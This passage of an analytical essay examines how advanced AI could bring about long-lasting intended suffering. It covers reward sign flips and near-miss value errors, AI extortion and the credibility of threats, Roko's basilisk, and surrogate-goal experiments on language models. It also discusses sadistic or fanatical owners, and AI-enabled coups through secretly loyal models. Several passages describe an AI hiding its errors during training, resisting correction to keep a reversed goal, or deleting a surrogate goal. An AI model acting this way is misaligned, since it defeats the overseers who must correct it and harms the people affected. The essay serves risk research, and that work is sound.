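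Tomasik gives two main examples for AI. The first is a sign flip, which he calls a toy case and hopes is unrealistic. In the second, subtler failure, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, and the minds it builds suffer from severe mental illness. He expects this failure to involve far less suffering per mind than a sign flip, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering. For the same reason, it falls outside the punishment scenario.

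A near miss can also lead to intended harm without reversing the whole scale. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that one wrong value can be enough to cause such harm. In their example, an AI controls two railway switches, with four possible arrangements. People give 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to turning one or the other, and 0 to turning both, which makes the trains crash. A faulty AI agrees on the first three values but gives the crash 1.0. It would pass any test that tolerated disagreement on one in four arrangements, and then it would cause the crash.

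When people regard no arrangement as perfect, only a test that permits no errors can exclude such an AI. Thirty switches have over a billion arrangements, so a single wrong value would be very hard to find. If people would be completely satisfied with many arrangements, the test can permit some errors. For example, if they rated 20 out of 100 arrangements as perfect, an AI would have to be wrong about at least 21 before it was certain to end up at the worst. If the world has a continuous range of states, however, some disastrous set of values passes the test no matter how strict it is.

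These proofs show that such an AI could exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that the proofs don't show how likely training is to produce one. They describe the values constructed for the continuous case as not particularly natural, and expect most natural results of a strict test to suit people well. A sign flip is at least a simple mistake, but it would be odd for a learning process to rank every outcome correctly except the worst and put that one at the top.

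One remedy they suggest is a quantilizer, an AI that picks at random from, say, the highest-scoring 1% of its options instead of always choosing the top one. If one option in a million has a disastrously inflated score, the quantilizer has only a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it. This would help much less against a complete reversal, because the entire top 1% would then be terrible options.

Tomasik argues that more research on aligning AI with human values could raise or lower the risk of a near miss. Near misses would hardly occur without such research, because nobody would be trying to give AI human values, and they wouldn't occur if the research were perfect. The risk must therefore peak somewhere in between, and the effect of more research depends on which side of the peak we are on.

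Tomasik also gives a calculation for people who mainly want to reduce suffering. Suppose the future will contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI a strong aversion to suffering could then remove at most that millionth, while a sign flip could bring about all the suffering that is possible. The aversion would therefore do more harm than good if the chance of a flip were above one in a million. He calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't commit to its conclusion. He also isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. An AI that nearly shared our values might refrain from the worst cruelty, while one indifferent to people would have no inhibition about painful experiments or simulations.

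### Would anyone notice in time?

The strongest reassurance about sign flips is that a complete reversal is very easy to spot. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the OpenAI incident, one participant puts the chance that an AI trained from scratch on the negative of its intended objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed at under one in a million. They think the AI would most likely fail to learn anything, as happened the many times they made this mistake. The figure is a judgement, and they went no lower because they distrust smaller probabilities in general. Another participant started with an estimate of roughly one in 3,000 and lowered it about tenfold.

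The first participant made an exception for a system that already knows a lot about the world and then receives a written goal, which it interprets literally. He or she doubted that developers would build AI that way. Language models partly fit the exception, since they acquire most of their knowledge before they learn which answers to prefer. GPT-2 could already write fluently when training with the reversed reward began. But developers change a model's behaviour gradually, through many examples, rather than by giving it a finished goal to read.

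A capable model would find it difficult to hide the error during training. If it behaved well to avoid suspicion, the reversed reward would give it low scores, and further training would push it towards openly behaving badly. This fits the 2019 run, where the problem was obvious once someone looked, although nobody looked until the run was over.

A reversed reward also tends to damage a model's abilities. If developers reward a model for programs that don't work, it will learn to write broken programs. A dangerous error would have to reverse the model's values without damaging its skills. The 2019 bug did this on a small scale, since the model's text stayed fluent.

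Some people worry more about errors made after an AI is released. Suppose an assistant keeps learning from a database in which a 1 means that a user was satisfied. An engineer changes the database so that a 1 means a complaint, but forgets to update the program that trains the assistant. The assistant then learns to provoke complaints, when it may be more capable and its developers may be less watchful. The surge in complaints would be a warning, but it would help only if people could still correct the system.

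Early detection works much less well against near misses that show up only in rare situations. The faulty railway AI behaves perfectly until it has a chance to cause the crash. So the errors most likely to escape notice are subtle ones, but most subtle errors have nothing to do with suffering. A sign flip in a complete account of human values would make an AI pursue suffering directly, but developers know about this error and can guard against it by having separate teams check the goal and by monitoring the training. I Have No Mouth outcomes from a reversed goal therefore seem much less likely than the simplicity of the mistake suggests, at least with current training methods.

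### Punishment without guilt

If such an error happened and nobody caught it, the AI would intend the suffering it caused, but this wouldn't be punishment in the ordinary sense, because the AI wouldn't believe its victims had done wrong. It would treat murderers and infants alike, and people who had opposed it the same as people who had helped build it. But if its original values included sparing the innocent before the guilty, a full reversal would make it spare the guilty first.

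If an error made human suffering an AI's terminal goal, its motive would be more durable than revenge, because there would be no offence against which to judge that people had suffered enough. The AI would also have a reason to resist correction, since changing its goal would lead to less suffering.

An AI with reversed goals might still have no use for the people now alive. If its goal were to cause as much suffering as possible, it might prefer artificial minds that took fewer resources to run. Using neuron counts as a crude measure, Tomasik estimates that a computer could simulate about 28 cows with the resources needed to simulate one human. Unless the reversed goal gave special weight to existing people, the AI might let them die and use the energy to run other minds.

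## Would an AI carry out a threat to punish?

An AI with no wish to hurt anyone might still threaten harm to make someone give in. It never has to carry out a threat that works, so the suffering comes from threats that fail.

Suppose an AI wants something worth 100 to it from a target that would otherwise refuse. Punishing the target would cost the AI 10, and the target gives in to a serious threat with probability q. If the AI binds itself to punish a refusal, its expected gain is:

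100q − 10(1 − q) = 110q − 10

The commitment pays if q is above 1/11, so even a one in ten chance that the target gives in is enough.

The threat isn't credible unless the threatener has committed to carrying it out. Once the target has refused, punishing it would only lower the threatener's payoff by 10, so a target that understands this will refuse. Baumann (2019) proves this for a simple two-step game in *Surrogate goals and private information*. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off and both sides act rationally at each step, the target refuses and the threatener does nothing. An AI might escape this problem by handing enforcement to another program with fixed instructions that the target can inspect.

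Spite can also make a threat credible, even without a commitment. If an AI values the target's suffering at 15 and loses 10 by punishing, it gains 5 overall, so it will punish. But if it feels this way about everyone, it also gains 5 by hurting a target that has obeyed, which leaves the target little reason to obey. A vengeful AI, which wants to hurt only those who refuse, can make far more effective threats.

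| Kind of AI | Punishes after a refusal? | Punishes after obedience? | Does obeying protect the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted | No | No | The target is safe anyway |
| Committed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vengeful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spiteful towards everyone | Yes | Yes | No |

If the AI knows that the target will never give in, q is zero and the AI only loses 10 by committing to punish. This removes its incentive to threaten, but not any incentive to punish out of spite.

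### How long would the punishment last?

The longer the threatened punishment, the more an AI loses by carrying it out. If it loses 10 units of value for each year of punishment, an AI that commits to 1,000 years loses 10,000 units when the target refuses. The commitment is then worthwhile only if q, the chance that the target gives in, is above 99%. An AI that controlled most of the Sun's energy could lose far less. At a thousandth of a unit per year, it would lose 1 unit over the 1,000 years, and q would need to be only about 1%. But an AI that powerful could usually take what it wanted without threatening anyone.

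A threatener also has a reason to exaggerate. In Baumann's game, the target gives in when the threatened harm, multiplied by the chance that the threatener will inflict it, outweighs the harm of giving in. If the target thinks that chance is 1%, the threatened harm has to be more than 100 times as bad as giving in. A threatener with little credibility might therefore threaten an enormous harm, although that could make the threat even harder to believe.

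After a refusal, the AI could have reason to keep punishing to protect its reputation. Suppose punishment uses resources worth 10 a year to the AI, and each further agent that gives in is worth 100. Continuing is worthwhile if it persuades more than one extra agent to give in every ten years. Those agents must be able to see that the punishment is still going on, or the AI could stop and pretend otherwise. They must also see stopping early as a sign of weakness, which is doubtful after the first few centuries.

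Macé and colleagues say there are fairly clear theoretical reasons to punish those who harm you if you expect to deal with them again. An AI that had defeated every rival and held all of humanity captive would have no such opponents left, except perhaps alien civilisations it might meet later. It could punish some captives to frighten others, but only if it needed something from them that it couldn't get by force. Otherwise, another year of punishment would only leave the AI worse off.

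The exception is a commitment the AI can't undo. A careful AI would limit the commitment so that the punishment ended once nobody was left to deter, but this would make the threat useless against its last opponent, who would know that the punishment would end as soon as it began. To deter that opponent, the AI would have to commit to continuing the punishment even when it no longer served any purpose. This is the clearest way for deterrence alone to produce a very long punishment, and it requires an AI that is strong enough to win but still needs a threat to do so.

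### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a user called Roko described a much stranger threat on LessWrong, the community blog that Yudkowsky founded. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* quotes his suggestion that a future AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about risks to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. The AI would otherwise be benevolent. *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* says the AI would make this threat so that it would be created earlier and in more possible worlds, which would improve many lives at the expense of a few victims.

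Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, because they would be better at predicting what it would do. Just hearing the argument was therefore supposedly dangerous, which is why people named it after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

Roko was arguing against building the kind of AI Yudkowsky had proposed, which would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Many later accounts instead treated Roko's argument as an appeal for donations.

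The argument relies on an unusual theory of rational choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $15. Refusing to cooperate pays more whatever the other player does. Causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, therefore recommends refusing even when the other player is an exact copy of oneself, so each copy gets $1. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends cooperating because the copies will choose alike, so each gets $10.

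Roko applied this reasoning across time. Suppose Alice lives now and Bob is an AI that will exist later. If Alice knows Bob's program exactly, she can work out that he will hurt her unless she leaves him money. Her decision then depends on what Bob's program would do, even though nobody has built him yet. If Bob follows timeless decision theory, he may see this connection as a reason to be the kind of AI that punishes.

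Most LessWrong users rejected the argument. They objected that once the AI exists, punishing people can't change what they did earlier and only wastes resources. A defender can reply that this objection assumes causal decision theory, which anyone who would cooperate with a copy of themselves has already rejected. Yudkowsky accepts this reply but thinks the argument fails anyway, because the person being threatened would need detailed knowledge of the AI. In 2014 he wrote that there was "literally nobody on Earth, including me, who has the knowledge" needed to be blackmailed this way. The AI would also do best if the person believed the threat and it then didn't carry it out. The person could rule out a bluff only by knowing the AI extremely well, and a vague fear that some AI might punish them gives no particular AI a reason to do it.

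*Many Gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one* quotes a related objection, that an AI can't have followed any strategy before someone wrote its code. The best answer is that the AI could still work out which strategy would benefit it if people had predicted that strategy. But this works only if people in the past could predict the AI's strategy, and they couldn't.

Countless opposite threats are also easy to imagine. One AI might punish people who didn't help to build it, while another might punish people who did. Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because disbelief risks hell, has the same problem, since some other god might punish people for believing in the wrong one. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* lists this among the standard objections.

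A defender's best reply is that the threats aren't equally likely. An AI can benefit when people help build it, so it has more reason to threaten those who don't help than those who do. This answers the objection about arbitrary threats, but not the one about AIs that rival companies and countries might build. Each of those AIs would gain from work on itself and lose from work on its competitors, and nobody in 2010 could have known which one to appease.

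A third objection is that refusing all blackmail is the better policy. If an AI can predict that people will refuse, it gains nothing by committing to punish them. A RationalWiki article, also titled *Roko's basilisk*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that on theories like his, rational agents "ignore blackmail threats". Defenders can fairly answer that nobody has proved this. The Alignment Forum article also says that no one has fully worked out such a theory or defined a situation in which blackmail never benefits the blackmailer. Defenders can add that real people aren't ideally rational and do give in when they are frightened.

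I find that last point convincing about people, but the argument still fails because a frightened person can't predict what a particular future AI will do. Fear can also work against whoever makes the threat. Roko took the threat seriously and concluded that nobody should build the AI, though the threat was supposed to make people help build it.

### The ban

Roko wrote in his post that one person at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had suffered terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky replied angrily, calling Roko an idiot and telling readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give the blackmailers a motive. He then deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years.

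Many outsiders concluded that Yudkowsky and his readers believed the argument. He later wrote that he had never thought Roko's version could be right. But he had worried that some variant might work, and thought spreading the idea couldn't benefit anyone. He was also indignant that Roko, who did think it might work, had published it.

The ban made the idea famous, but it also kept LessWrong users from explaining on their own site why they rejected it. For several years the main source on it was RationalWiki, whose editors misunderstood what Roko was arguing for. In 2014 the magazine Slate called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The writer Gwern reported that only a few LessWrong users seemed to take it very seriously, and Yudkowsky eventually called removing the post "a huge mistake".

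### Hurting people to put pressure on an AI

Threats between AIs that exist at the same time are much more plausible, because each might be able to inspect the other's program and both still have something to gain or lose. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann considers an AI that controls valuable resources and has learned what people want. A rival that wants those resources might threaten to do whatever people would most hate, such as kill them.

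This threat works only against an AI that cares about people, so aligning one AI could give others a reason to take hostages. Macé and colleagues similarly think conflict between AIs matters most when at least one partly shares human goals. If none does, the AIs may ignore human preferences whether or not they fight.

Even very capable AIs could carry out threats because neither side knows exactly what the other will do. Suppose one AI threatens to hurt people unless a second AI gives in. The second AI counts giving in as a loss of 100 and the harm to people as a loss of 1,000, and it thinks there is a 5% chance that the threat is real. Its expected loss from refusing is 50, so it refuses. If its estimate is right, the first AI hurts people in one such case out of 20, although both AIs acted sensibly on what they knew.

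AIs can also make commitments that conflict. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may commit before learning that their demands add up to 120%.

Yudkowsky suggests a way to make excessive demands unprofitable. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one demands $6. If the other refuses, both get nothing. The other should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand earns just under $5 on average (6 × 5/6 = 5), less than a fair split would. This discourages greed, but if the threat is to hurt people, they would suffer whenever the AI refused and the threatener carried out the threat. The two AIs might also disagree about what is fair.

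Spite would make such conflicts more likely, because a spiteful AI counts its opponent's losses as a benefit. But if an AI were made less spiteful, its rivals might think it less willing to fight and offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, partly because rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is.

Deterrence could also last longest when one AI extorts another. Two AIs that couldn't defeat each other might stay in a standoff for centuries while one of them held people the other cared about. The AI holding the hostages would want to keep them alive, but would have a reason to hurt them only when that might win a concession or make its next threat more believable.

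### Threatening something harmless instead

Baumann's proposed remedy is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what matters. For example, an AI might be made to care strongly about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres wide. A rival would then threaten to make the sphere rather than to hurt people. The AI might still give in and lose resources, but if it refused and the rival carried out the threat, the result would be a harmless metal sphere.

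The rival has to believe that the AI cares about the sphere, and the sphere has to be about as good a target as people are. The rival will keep threatening people if the sphere is a worse target, while a better one will attract more threats and lose the AI more resources. If the change made threats less profitable overall, rivals might harm what the AI originally cared about to punish it for adopting the change.

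The balance is hard to get right because a rival may have private information about which threat suits it better, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out. In an example from Baumann's 2019 model, the rival chooses the harmless target half the time if the two targets are equally attractive on average. Making the harmless target two units more attractive raises that figure to about 92%, but it also makes the AI's expected loss of bargaining power more than three and a half times as large.

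The sphere resembles the decoy piece of paper that Yudkowsky considered as a protection against sign flips, and has the same weakness. The AI might delete the surrogate goal to avoid threats against that goal. Baumann thinks this problem can be solved, for instance by making the AI value keeping the goal. He also suggests that an AI which chose its policies as a whole might take threats against the sphere seriously without any change to its goals.

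*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on language models, using 101 scenarios written with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The aim was to make a model give in to the second threat exactly as often as it would to the first.

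Simply instructing the models to do this worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a three-step method. In that method, a model first decides whether a threat is against the surrogate goal. If so, it rewrites the threat as the ordinary one, then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

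In preliminary tests, some models never gave in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect this is because people in the training data rarely make a threat unless it would bother the target, so a model may assume that even an absurd threat matters. The researchers had to rewrite the prompts to get useful variation, so the results don't show how these models would normally respond to extortion.

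The experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The models played only the target of a threat, and they could only give in or refuse. Nobody has shown that an AI making threats would choose to burn money when it could hurt someone instead.

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study agents that can read each other's code and renegotiate when their demands clash. Under certain assumptions about what the agents believe, each will want to use a safe Pareto improvement, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. Another safe Pareto improvement is to simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting.

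The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use such arrangements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because early AIs or their developers could rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals may also work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

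All these arrangements assume that the threatener wants a concession and would be just as willing to threaten something harmless. A spiteful AI wants suffering, so a harmless substitute such as a platinum sphere would not satisfy it.

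## Could people use an obedient AI to punish others?

An AI with no wish to hurt anyone could still punish people for centuries because its owner told it to. Unlike spite learned in training or a reversed goal, this doesn't require anything to go wrong with the AI. It would carry out its owner's wish to punish by providing guarding, surveillance and life support for longer than any human tyrant could organise them.

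Researchers call an AI intent-aligned if it does what its user wants. Progress towards intent alignment would make an AI less likely to become spiteful by accident, but also more useful to a spiteful owner.

### Sadistic leaders

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry about leaders with high levels of four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate others to gain power or money, narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance, psychopaths lack empathy and guilt, and sadists enjoy other people's suffering. The traits tend to occur together, and Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had them. According to Albert Speer, one of his ministers, Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him in 1944, although watching it in private could not have deterred anyone.

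People with these traits often crave power and may be unusually good at getting it because they are willing to deceive. Althaus and Baumann ask what would have happened if Hitler or Stalin had had an aligned AI and the technology to upload his mind. He might have ruled permanently, with nobody left to restrain him.

The historical evidence linking leaders' sadism to the harm they did is weak. Historians may look harder for signs of sadism in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain more of the harm than personality does. Some autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore, used their power fairly well. This suggests a leader's character matters, but a few examples aren't enough to separate the effects of character from those of circumstances.

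The wish to hurt someone is not rare. *What is malevolence?* reports that over 16% of more than 37,000 survey respondents agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. This is close to spite, because it includes a willingness to suffer in order to hurt someone else. But the statement doesn't specify how much suffering or for how long, so someone with an ordinary grudge against a former boss could agree with it. Many people with dark traits dislike those traits in themselves, so some might ask a powerful AI to remove their urge to hurt others instead of satisfying it.

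An AI might try to satisfy a sadist with convincing imitation victims that feel nothing. Experiments cited in *What is malevolence?* suggest that this would work only if the AI deceived him, because sadists care whether their victims really suffer. But a sadist who wants to watch might need only a few victims, since nobody can watch billions of people.

### Fanatics who believe in deserved suffering

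Althaus and co-authors argue in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) that ideological fanatics might produce even worse outcomes. The paper defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are willing to use any means, including extreme violence. The two groups overlap, because the leaders of fanatical movements have usually had dark traits as well.

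A sadist usually wants pleasure for himself and might give up his victims for something he enjoys more, whereas a fanatic can believe that hurting people is a duty. Most people want some retribution, but only against fairly few people and not endlessly. Fanatics may drop both limits, because they can see everyone who disagrees with them as guilty and no punishment as enough.

They might also keep finding new people to punish. Althaus and co-authors describe a "purity spiral", in which members of a movement prove their devotion by demanding ever harsher measures. Anyone who proposed executing enemies might look weak beside someone who proposed punishing them forever, and the movement might keep widening its definition of an enemy. Something similar happened during the Terror in revolutionary France and Mao's Cultural Revolution, though Althaus and co-authors call an endless spiral far-fetched.

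A religious fanatic might try to build a hell because scripture describes one. Most believers would regard this as blasphemy, since Christianity and Islam both reserve that judgement for God, and Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has advocated it. They worry about a powerful person who misreads the doctrine or uses it to excuse sadism. They also suggest that an AI built to please such a person might create a hell without being told to, so that the world matched his beliefs. The AI would have to be extraordinarily sycophantic, and this seems much less likely than a direct order. A secular fanatic could order the same punishment for traitors or class enemies.

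### How many people say they want a hell?

To find out how common such attitudes are, Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They recruited respondents through Prolific and Positly, two services that pay people to take part in online studies. They analysed the answers of only 1,084 respondents, about a third.

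To be included, respondents had to pass two attention checks, say they had answered honestly, and give a plausible age. The researchers also looked for contradictions. They asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life, and later what share deserves unbearable pain forever. They excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%.

Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale, where 5 or more counted as agreement:

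- **Create hell:** if there were no hell, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
- **Would create a system:** the respondent would, if able, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever".
- **Want a system:** the world should have a system of this kind.

To meet the combined criterion, respondents who agreed also had to choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should be in unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserves this.

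| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Would create a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| Want a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

Many more people agreed with a single statement than met the combined criterion. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% also thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. So about half of those who had endorsed suffering "forever" chose a shorter time when asked directly. They may have answered carelessly, or thought of hell as a threat that keeps people from doing wrong.

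**Careless answers.** Random clicking can't explain the results. Suppose the question about duration had ten options. Someone who clicked at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing that we should create hell, a 1 in 10 chance of choosing "Forever" and about a 99% chance of putting the slider at 1% or more:

3/7 × 1/10 × 0.99 ≈ 4%

So even if everyone had clicked at random, only about 4% would have met the criterion. But people who barely read the questions may instead have noticed the words "evil people" and chosen the harshest answer each time. The researchers also checked a stricter sample of 748 people who were fluent in the survey's language and whose written answers showed that they had taken it seriously. The results were similar, though somewhat less punitive.

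The survey is poor evidence that one country is more punitive than another. If the 1,084 respondents were spread evenly, each country would have about 180, and a result of 20% would have a margin of error of about six points. Only 13% of the Pakistani respondents passed the checks, so those who remained may be unusual. The samples also weren't representative. Among the Americans, 39% of those recruited through Prolific called themselves atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of those recruited through Positly. The Positly figure is much closer to the one in representative surveys.

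Professional translators worked on the survey, but a word for "evil" or "deserving" can be narrower in one language than in another. This might explain some of the differences between countries, but not the American and British results. Believers may also have read the statement about hell as asking whether God's justice is good, and agreed with it to express their faith. But the other two statements, which don't mention hell, were nearly as popular, and China was in the higher group even though most people there are atheists or agnostics.

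Respondents only had to agree with a statement, and the survey showed them no victim. Some who condemned evil people in general would surely recoil from hurting a particular person. The researchers reply that a powerful AI could make acting on such a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey, because a ruler could state what he wanted and never see the result. That is a good reply about giving the order, but unlike a respondent, who answers once, a ruler could change his mind at any time during the punishment.

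Support for creating hell correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25) and with signs of fanaticism (0.26–0.37). Each measure accounts for about 6% to 14% of the variation in support (the square of its correlation), so many people who endorsed a hell are probably neither sadists nor fanatics. This makes the attitude look more ordinary, but perhaps also less firmly held.

### What past atrocities show

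Althaus and co-authors also counted deaths from intentional mass killing since 1800. They found 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68%. They judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Of the other two, they attribute the First World War mainly to rivalry between great powers and King Leopold II's rule in the Congo mainly to greed.

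The exact score depends on several choices:

- They split the Second World War into three events. If they had counted it as one, it would still, together with the Taiping Rebellion and the killings under Stalin and Mao, account for most of the deaths in the original top ten.
- They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse. They excluded famines in British India, which killed 25–30 million people, and the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million.
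- They used total deaths for three nineteenth-century events, including those from hunger and disease. Direct violence caused only about half of the deaths in the Taiping Rebellion.
- They didn't adjust for the size of the world's population. If they had, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the list and reduced the score from eight to seven.

Counting only intentional killing makes sense because the punishment scenario is about intended suffering. This restriction doesn't guarantee that fanatics will make up most of the list, since people also kill deliberately for land or profit.

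Deciding who counts as a fanatic is harder. The authors made these classifications themselves and say they aren't historians. In Indonesia in 1965–66, soldiers and militias killed at least half a million people in an anti-communist purge that the United States supported. If anti-communism counts as fanatical in that case, almost any ideology could count once its followers had killed enough people.

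One reader objected that the Mongols killed on an enormous scale to build an empire, without thinking their enemies evil. He compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. He thought the real cause was unequal power, so the remedy was to spread power out. The authors replied that a ruler who only wanted conquest would have no reason to make anyone suffer forever.

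That reply is convincing, but it limits what the death tolls can show. Most of the fanatics on the list killed their enemies, whereas the scenario requires a ruler who keeps them alive. The authors used deaths because they are easier to count than suffering, and they admit that torture is probably more relevant. Their closest example is North Korea. They say its government has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, but most of the country's 26 million people live in misery, and the government holds political prisoners in camps. They also argue that the cruelty in Nazi, Soviet and Khmer Rouge camps often went beyond what deterrence or interrogation required. There is good evidence that fanatics in power do terrible harm, and some that they punish for its own sake, but much less that they would choose endless punishment over killing.

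### Taking power with AI

Past dictators needed thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom could refuse an order. AI systems that did this work would remove that check. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* draws on a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups*, which describes two ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Someone could secretly make AI systems loyal to one person, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful ones. For example, a secretly loyal AI might run an army's drones normally for years, until that person ordered it to attack the government.

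Fanatics have often taken power by force, as Lenin and Mao did. Hitler turned to elections only after his 1923 coup attempt failed. But if AI made it possible to seize power with little violence, ambitious people who would never lead an armed uprising might also try. Althaus and his co-authors therefore think that fanatics may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup, but that the results would be far worse if fanatics succeeded.

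Fanatics are currently in a weak position. Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, the three states that the authors consider clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, produce about 0.5% of the world's economic output, and the leading AI companies are American. Fanatical states might still steal a trained model. Another reader pointed out that an American lead in AI wouldn't necessarily leave voters in charge, because by default a company's chief executive or board would control its AI.

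### Would an AI refuse?

Today's chatbots refuse many harmful requests, and Davidson and his co-authors want developers to give AI systems rules against helping with coups. These refusals could be a stronger barrier than human conscience. A dictator whose soldiers refuse an order can look for others who will obey, but every copy of an AI model has the same training, so all of them might refuse.

They might also all obey if someone retrained the model. The experiments with insecure code showed that a little retraining can make a model malicious, and deliberately removing its refusals may be no harder. Refusals therefore protect us mainly from people who can talk to an AI but can't change it, and a ruler who owned the AI could change it.

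The answer also depends on what developers train the AI to do. An AI trained to carry out its user's wishes will carry out cruel ones too. If it is trained to follow written principles, its behaviour depends on who writes them, and a fanatic could choose *Mein Kampf*. Developers also don't always get the behaviour they want. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".

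Althaus and co-authors suggest that AI systems that obey the law might help, because coups are illegal. That protection could disappear after a successful coup, when the new ruler could write the laws.

Protection against cruel owners can conflict with protection against errors. Max Harms proposes an AI with no values of its own. A sign flip would have little to reverse in such an AI, but the AI would carry out a cruel order. An AI that refuses cruel orders has to recognise cruelty, yet Yudkowsky wants an early AI's goals to exclude detailed information about what people dread. If the AI also resisted retraining, its owner couldn't train it to obey cruel orders, but nobody could correct its mistakes either. Developers could build an AI that refuses cruel orders but accepts retraining, though this would work only while decent people controlled the training.

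### Could anything change their minds or stop them?

Some people hope that a cruel ruler would become kinder if his AI helped him think, but Althaus and co-authors doubt that this would work on a fanatic. Even if the AI made him more like the person he wished to be, he might wish to be more devout. Yudkowsky once suggested that to build an aligned superintelligence, terrorists might need enough humility to realise that it shouldn't simply follow their commandments. Althaus and co-authors reply that terrorists could steal the technology instead.

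In one scenario, a religious dictator gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work had been a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that aimed to please him might leave his beliefs alone.

Some fanatics can be persuaded. In an experiment by Costello and others (2024), conversations with an AI model lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, even among strong believers. But those people had agreed to take part, while a dictator could order his AI not to argue with him.

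Bargaining might work better with a sadist than with a fanatic. A selfish ruler might release his captives in return for something he wanted more. Fanatics often have sacred values, which they refuse to trade for anything, so they might see an offer in exchange for releasing people they consider guilty as a bribe. Bargaining also requires someone outside the ruler's control who has something to offer. Even if such a person existed, rewarding the ruler for stopping might encourage others to take captives.

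Outsiders could also try to stop him by force. Fanatical governments tend to reject inconvenient evidence, drive away talented people and make enemies of possible allies, so they often lose to more open societies. But North Korea shows that a poor, isolated regime can survive if attacking it is too dangerous. Popular protest has not brought down the most extreme regimes. Foreign armies defeated the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died.

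A cruel ruler wouldn't need to control the whole world, only a territory that nobody was willing to invade. Althaus and his co-authors propose a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme suffering on anyone who hasn't consented to it. To enforce it, someone would need enough power to overrule every other ruler, and if a fanatic gained that power, nobody else would be strong enough to intervene.

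## How to estimate the probability, and why estimates differ so much

The simplest way to estimate the chance of the scenario is to choose a probability range for each of its four conditions and multiply them. The numbers in the table below are invented and only illustrate the method. The second row covers both whether anyone survives the takeover and whether the controller has the technology to keep them alive for so long.

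| Condition | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI, or people who command one, gains lasting control | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |
| The controller keeps people alive | 0.05 | 0.6 | 12 |
| It wants them to suffer | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 2,000 |
| The motive lasts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
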